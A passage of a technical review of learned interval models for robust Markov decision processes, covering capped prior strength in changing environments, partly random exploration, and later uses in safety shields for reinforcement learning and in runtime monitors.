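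The error was probably in the written formula and not in the program, because the reported results for the unfavourable betting game don't fit the faulty formula. With 1,502 transitions, that formula gives a half-width of about 0.001 after a single observation. One early win would then produce an interval of roughly [0.525, 0.527], and the robust policy would start betting, as it does with MAP estimates. The first bet wins in a fifth of all runs, so the mistake should be visible in the average over 100 runs. Yet Suilen and colleagues report that PAC never switched to a worse policy in this game. This result fits the corrected formula, whose half-width after one observation is greater than 1. Only the code can confirm where the error was. Suilen, Simão and Parker include instructions for repeating all the experiments with the same 100 random seeds, so anyone could check the program and compare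 the two formulas.

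## Changing environments and later uses of the method

In the six benchmark tests, the true probabilities never changed. Suilen and colleagues also consider probabilities that change suddenly at a time the learner does not know. For example, a car may slip more often once it starts to rain. They assume that the graph stays the same, so the method cannot learn that a new route has opened.

### Capping the prior strength

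An LUI built from a lot of data reacts slowly to change because its prior strength grows with every observation. Suppose an action has succeeded in 95% of 100,000 attempts, and its true probability of success then drops to 5%. New attempts count only as much as old ones, so the centre of the interval falls to 50% only after about 100,000 more attempts.

Suilen and colleagues solve this by capping the strength. The interval itself moves by the same rule as before, but after N new observations the two strengths become:

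new n_min = min(n_min + N, cap_min)

new n_max = min(n_max + N, cap_max)

With a cap of [20, 30], the old interval never counts for more than 30 observations. The table shows the effect on a very narrow interval around 0.95, for an action with two successors, when a batch of 100 attempts contains only 5 successes. These data conflict with the interval, so the update uses the lower strength. The last column shows the typical random error of the interval's centre if the true probability stays at 0.95, assuming batches of 20 for the capped intervals.

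| Cap | Strength used | Centre after the batch | New attempts needed to reach 0.5 in one batch | Typical error without a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [20, 30] | 20 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.028 |
| [200, 300] | 200 | 0.65 | 200 | 0.011 |
| None, after 1,000 attempts | about 1,000 | 0.87 | about 1,000 | 0.007 |
| None, after 100,000 attempts | about 100,000 | 0.949 | about 100,000 | 0.0007 |

A low cap makes the interval adapt quickly but leaves it noisy. The 2022 paper describes what the cap gives up as "some rate of convergence", but Suilen's thesis more accurately describes it as "theoretical convergence". A capped interval fluctuates forever if the batches stay the same size, but it can still converge if they keep growing, as they may when the learner waits for a visit count to double before each update.

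The cap also affects the width of the interval. With two successors and the default prior, every update multiplies the width of an LUI by n/(n + N), which is one half when the strength n and the batch size N are both 20. Ten updates then make the interval about a thousand times narrower, while its typical error stays at 0.028. The interval is then in effect a single estimate, and the robust policy loses its safety margin. Testing each end separately, as Walter and Augustin do, would preserve some width.

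LUIs therefore adapt mainly by moving rather than widening, although Suilen presents widening as the mechanism. His thesis illustrates a change with an interval that widens from [0.65, 0.75] to [0.1, 1.0] and later narrows to [0.2, 0.3]. No single update can produce this widening, because both ends move towards the same observed frequency, so the lower end cannot fall while the upper end rises.

### Why exploration must be partly random

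A cap helps only if new data arrive. The optimistic policy keeps sampling the action that looks best, so the learner soon detects when that action gets worse, but it may never detect an improvement in an action it has stopped using.

In the chain, for example, the three actions succeed with probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5 before the change. Suppose the learner has tried the second action six times in some state and failed each time, which lowers the upper end of its interval to 5/11, or about 0.45. The environment then swaps the probabilities of the first two actions. The first action's interval falls towards 0.05, and the third action now looks best, at about 0.5. The optimistic policy can settle on the third action and never again try the second, which now succeeds 95% of the time.

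Suilen and colleagues therefore make exploration partly random. With probability ξ the learner follows the optimistic policy, and otherwise it picks one of the other actions at random. At ξ = 0.8, it takes each of the chain's two other actions 10% of the time. At ξ = 1.0, it always follows the optimistic policy.

Random actions slow the learner on the chain, because a single failure sends it back to the start. At ξ = 0.8, its average chance of success per step falls from 0.95 to 0.815 even when the optimistic policy is correct. Reaching the end then takes about 2,000 steps on average instead of 68.5. The robust policy given to the user contains no random actions, but a real system would have to accept the worse performance they cause for as long as it needed to watch for changes.

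### The tests

Suilen and colleagues tested adaptation on the chain and the betting game. On the chain, they swapped the success probabilities of the best and worst actions, which reversed the best policy. In the betting game, they lowered the probability of winning from 0.8 to 0.2. The change came after 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 trajectories. They tested each of these times with three cap settings ([20, 30], [200, 300] and no cap) and two values of ξ (0.8 and 1.0).

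"Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes" compares LUI with MAP estimation and a modified UCRL2, capping the priors of both in a similar way. It leaves out PAC intervals because Hoeffding's inequality assumes that all samples come from one fixed distribution. After the environment changes, an interval built from both old and new data has no meaningful confidence level.

On the chain, LUI was the only method that reached an optimal policy both before and after the change. Lower caps made it adapt faster. Suilen adds that it also adapted quickly without a cap if the change came after 100 or 1,000 trajectories, but clearly needed one if the change came after 100,000. Random exploration was also necessary on the chain.

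It mattered less in the betting game, where the best policy after the change is never to bet. The outcome of not betting is already known, so the learner only has to detect that its current bets have started to lose.

These results show that LUI can recover from a change, but they are weaker evidence that its intervals are the reason. Every uncertain action in both tests has exactly two outcomes, so no interval could have widened under the published rule. Neither the paper nor the thesis gives the formula for capping the MAP prior. If the cap limits the total number of remembered observations while keeping their proportions, MAP would discount old data much as LUI does. If it limits the count of each outcome separately, all the counts would eventually reach the same limit and the estimates would drift towards equal probabilities, which would seriously handicap MAP.

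The tests also measured only how well the robust policy performed, not whether its worst-case value was a reliable bound. That value can be badly wrong just after a change. On the chain, a learner with plenty of data computes a worst-case value of roughly 70 steps to reach the end. If the probabilities then swap, the same policy needs more than 10^37 steps on average. A user who stops the learning at that moment receives the old value with no warning, so in a changing environment "anytime" means only that a policy is always available.

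### The thesis and its list of limitations

The 2022 paper treats changing environments as one feature of a method for learning a fixed MDP. Suilen's thesis makes them the central contribution and presents the method as robust reinforcement learning. The paper reported that only LUI found optimal policies both before and after the change. The thesis limits this finding to the chain, but still concludes that LUI is robust to changing environments and that MAP and UCRL2 are not.

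The thesis uses the same update rule as the 2022 paper, but it calls the cap a "sliding window" that discards old data. Under the cap, the weight of old data falls gradually. With a strength of 20 and batches of 20, the latest batch has a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, and the one before that an eighth. A true sliding window would keep, say, the last 1,000 observations and ignore everything earlier.

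Suilen lists three limitations. The first is that LUI has few formal guarantees. He suggests that a high enough prior strength could probably give PAC guarantees through Hoeffding's inequality, but a strong prior keeps intervals wide and makes them slow to adapt when the environment changes. He finds it more interesting to look for guarantees about the changes themselves. With a model of how fast and in which direction the environment can change, researchers might be able to prove how quickly the learner adapts or how reliable its intervals are.

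The second limitation is that the user must know the graph, and the third is that the method works only with intervals. Suilen would like similar update rules for other sets of probabilities, such as those that limit the total difference from an estimated distribution.

### LUIs with shared parameters

Suilen also points to a 2024 study in which Schnitzer, Abate and Parker used LUIs to learn parametric MDPs, where a few shared parameters determine many transition probabilities. On the rainy grid, for instance, one parameter for the weather could determine the chance of slipping in every cell. They write in their appendix that LUIs are not guaranteed to contain the true model but are tighter in practice.

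### Shields for learning agents

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use the intervals to make exploration safer. A shield stops a learning agent from taking actions that are too risky. Computing one normally requires the true probabilities, but Brorholt and colleagues, who include Jansen, assume that only the graph is known and estimate the probabilities while the agent learns.

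Their robust shield allows an action if, in the worst case, the agent can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. If no action meets this standard, the shield allows those whose worst-case probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's. An optimistic version uses the best case instead. For example, if an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

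The robust shield, like exploration with a robust policy, could keep the agent away from untried but safe areas forever. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5% of its steps and choose any action at random. The agent then keeps collecting new data, but the shield does not protect it in those steps.

They tested LUI, PAC and MAP in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each run 100 times. Their default was LUI with the usual strength of [5, 10]. In every environment except the aircraft one, most methods needed only one or two updates before the shield could usually find actions that met its safety standard. The exception was the robust PAC shield, which sometimes had too little data for sufficiently precise intervals. In a run on a grid with a predator in the middle, the robust LUI and PAC shields let the agent find narrow paths to the goal,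 but with MAP it hardly left the starting area.

The next table shows results for robust LUI shields that Brorholt and colleagues recomputed every 250, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes. Each cell gives the final policy's average reward and its probability of an unsafe episode.

| Environment | Every 250 | Every 1,000 (default) | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94, 12.9% | 14.89, 8.3% | 14.72, 7.0% |
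| Grid with a predator | −10.74, 9.7% | 5.27, 4.5% | 6.06, 4.0% |
| Grid with holes | 78.71, 5.4% | 57.05, 3.6% | 57.93, 3.6% |
| Two roads, one risky | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% | 5.12, 0.0% |
| Flight near a gravity well | −2.32, 0.0% | 8.27, 3.9% | 12.92, 8.2% |

The shield made the biggest difference in the last two environments. Without one, the agent learned to take the risky road in one environment, which was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, and crashed into the gravity well in almost every episode of the other. Not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward in the gravity well environment. The agent earned 19.86 with 4.5% unsafe episodes under a shield computed from the true probabilities, but only 8.27 with 3.9% unsafe episodes under the default LUI shield.

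A robust shield did not always lead to a safer policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent found a mediocre route early and collected most of its data there. The intervals along this route became narrow, which made it look safer than routes with little data, so the shield forced the agent to stay on it. An optimistic shield let the agent explore more freely. More frequent updates led to less safe policies in this environment, possibly because the shield committed the agent to a route sooner.

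This study supports LUI as a practical choice when data are limited, but it does not test how the intervals respond to a change in the environment. Its environments are static, and in the pseudocode each update computes the intervals from the complete table of counts. If the program does the same, every LUI comes from a single update of its initial interval, so conflicts between old and new batches never arise.

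### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor tracks a system and raises an alarm when the risk of an accident becomes too high. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses LUIs to build monitors for systems with noisy sensors. In one example, an aircraft may have to abort its landing because of vehicles near the runway. The monitor does not have the vehicles' exact positions, but the designers can record these in simulations and use them to learn the transition probabilities.

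The result is an interval hidden Markov model, which has intervals for the transition probabilities and describes the likely sensor readings in each state. From a series of readings, the monitor computes the highest risk that the intervals allow. Skurka and colleagues prove that this never understates the risk compared with an ideal monitor, provided that the true model lies inside the intervals. LUIs guarantee that condition only in the limit of unlimited data, so the evidence that the monitor doesn't understate the risk after a finite amount of data is experimental.

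They found that LUIs narrow quickly in states the system visits often but stay wide for a long time in those it rarely visits. They therefore check the learned model on sample sensor readings and collect more simulations of similar situations where the lowest and highest possible risks are far apart. In one benchmark, this gave an equally good monitor after visiting about two thirds as many states, but in another it made little difference.

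Skurka and colleagues ran each method ten times per benchmark and compared the interval monitor with one that used single estimated probabilities. In a benchmark with 1,001 states where one robot tracks another, the monitor with single estimates understated the risk in almost half of the test cases, while the interval monitor almost always overstated it. In another example, which they built to include very rare but dangerous situations, the single estimates sometimes made a high risk look low, and the wide intervals prevented this.

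In a version of snakes and ladders, the interval monitor noticeably understated the risk when the learner lacked some of the variables that describe the state. It also had trouble with large models. For an airport model with 10,760 states, every method gave results far from the ideal monitor's, and the computation for a model with 21,520 states did not finish within twelve hours.

Their account of the update rule differs slightly from the original. If any observed frequency falls outside its interval, they use the lower strength for both ends. This makes every conflict narrow the interval faster, although they describe it as a more conservative response to conflicting data. The good results therefore come from intervals that start wide and stay wide where data are scarce, rather than from intervals that widen again after a conflict.

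### Simão's related work

Simão has also worked on safe policy improvement, which aims to improve on an existing policy, such as a hospital's current treatment rules. It uses a fixed set of data produced by that policy and allows no further exploration. According to Suilen, the new policy must, with high probability, perform at least as well as the old one, within a small tolerance. A common algorithm achieves this by changing the old policy only where there are enough data. The robust policy in the 2022 paper instead has a worst-case value, which may be safe but lower than the existing policy's value.

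In 2019, Simão and Matthijs Spaan studied safe policy improvement for environments whose states consist of several variables. In 2020, Simão and his coauthors extended the approach to cases where the old policy is unknown and only the data it generated are available.

The next step named in the 2022 paper was partially observable environments, in which the decision-maker receives only incomplete or noisy information about the current state. Simão contributed to work on robust policies for such environments in 2025, but learning the intervals is a separate problem. LUIs depend on counting how often each state follows another, which the learner cannot do directly when it cannot see the states. Suilen's thesis computes robust policies for this setting from given intervals and still lists learning LUIs under partial observation as future work.
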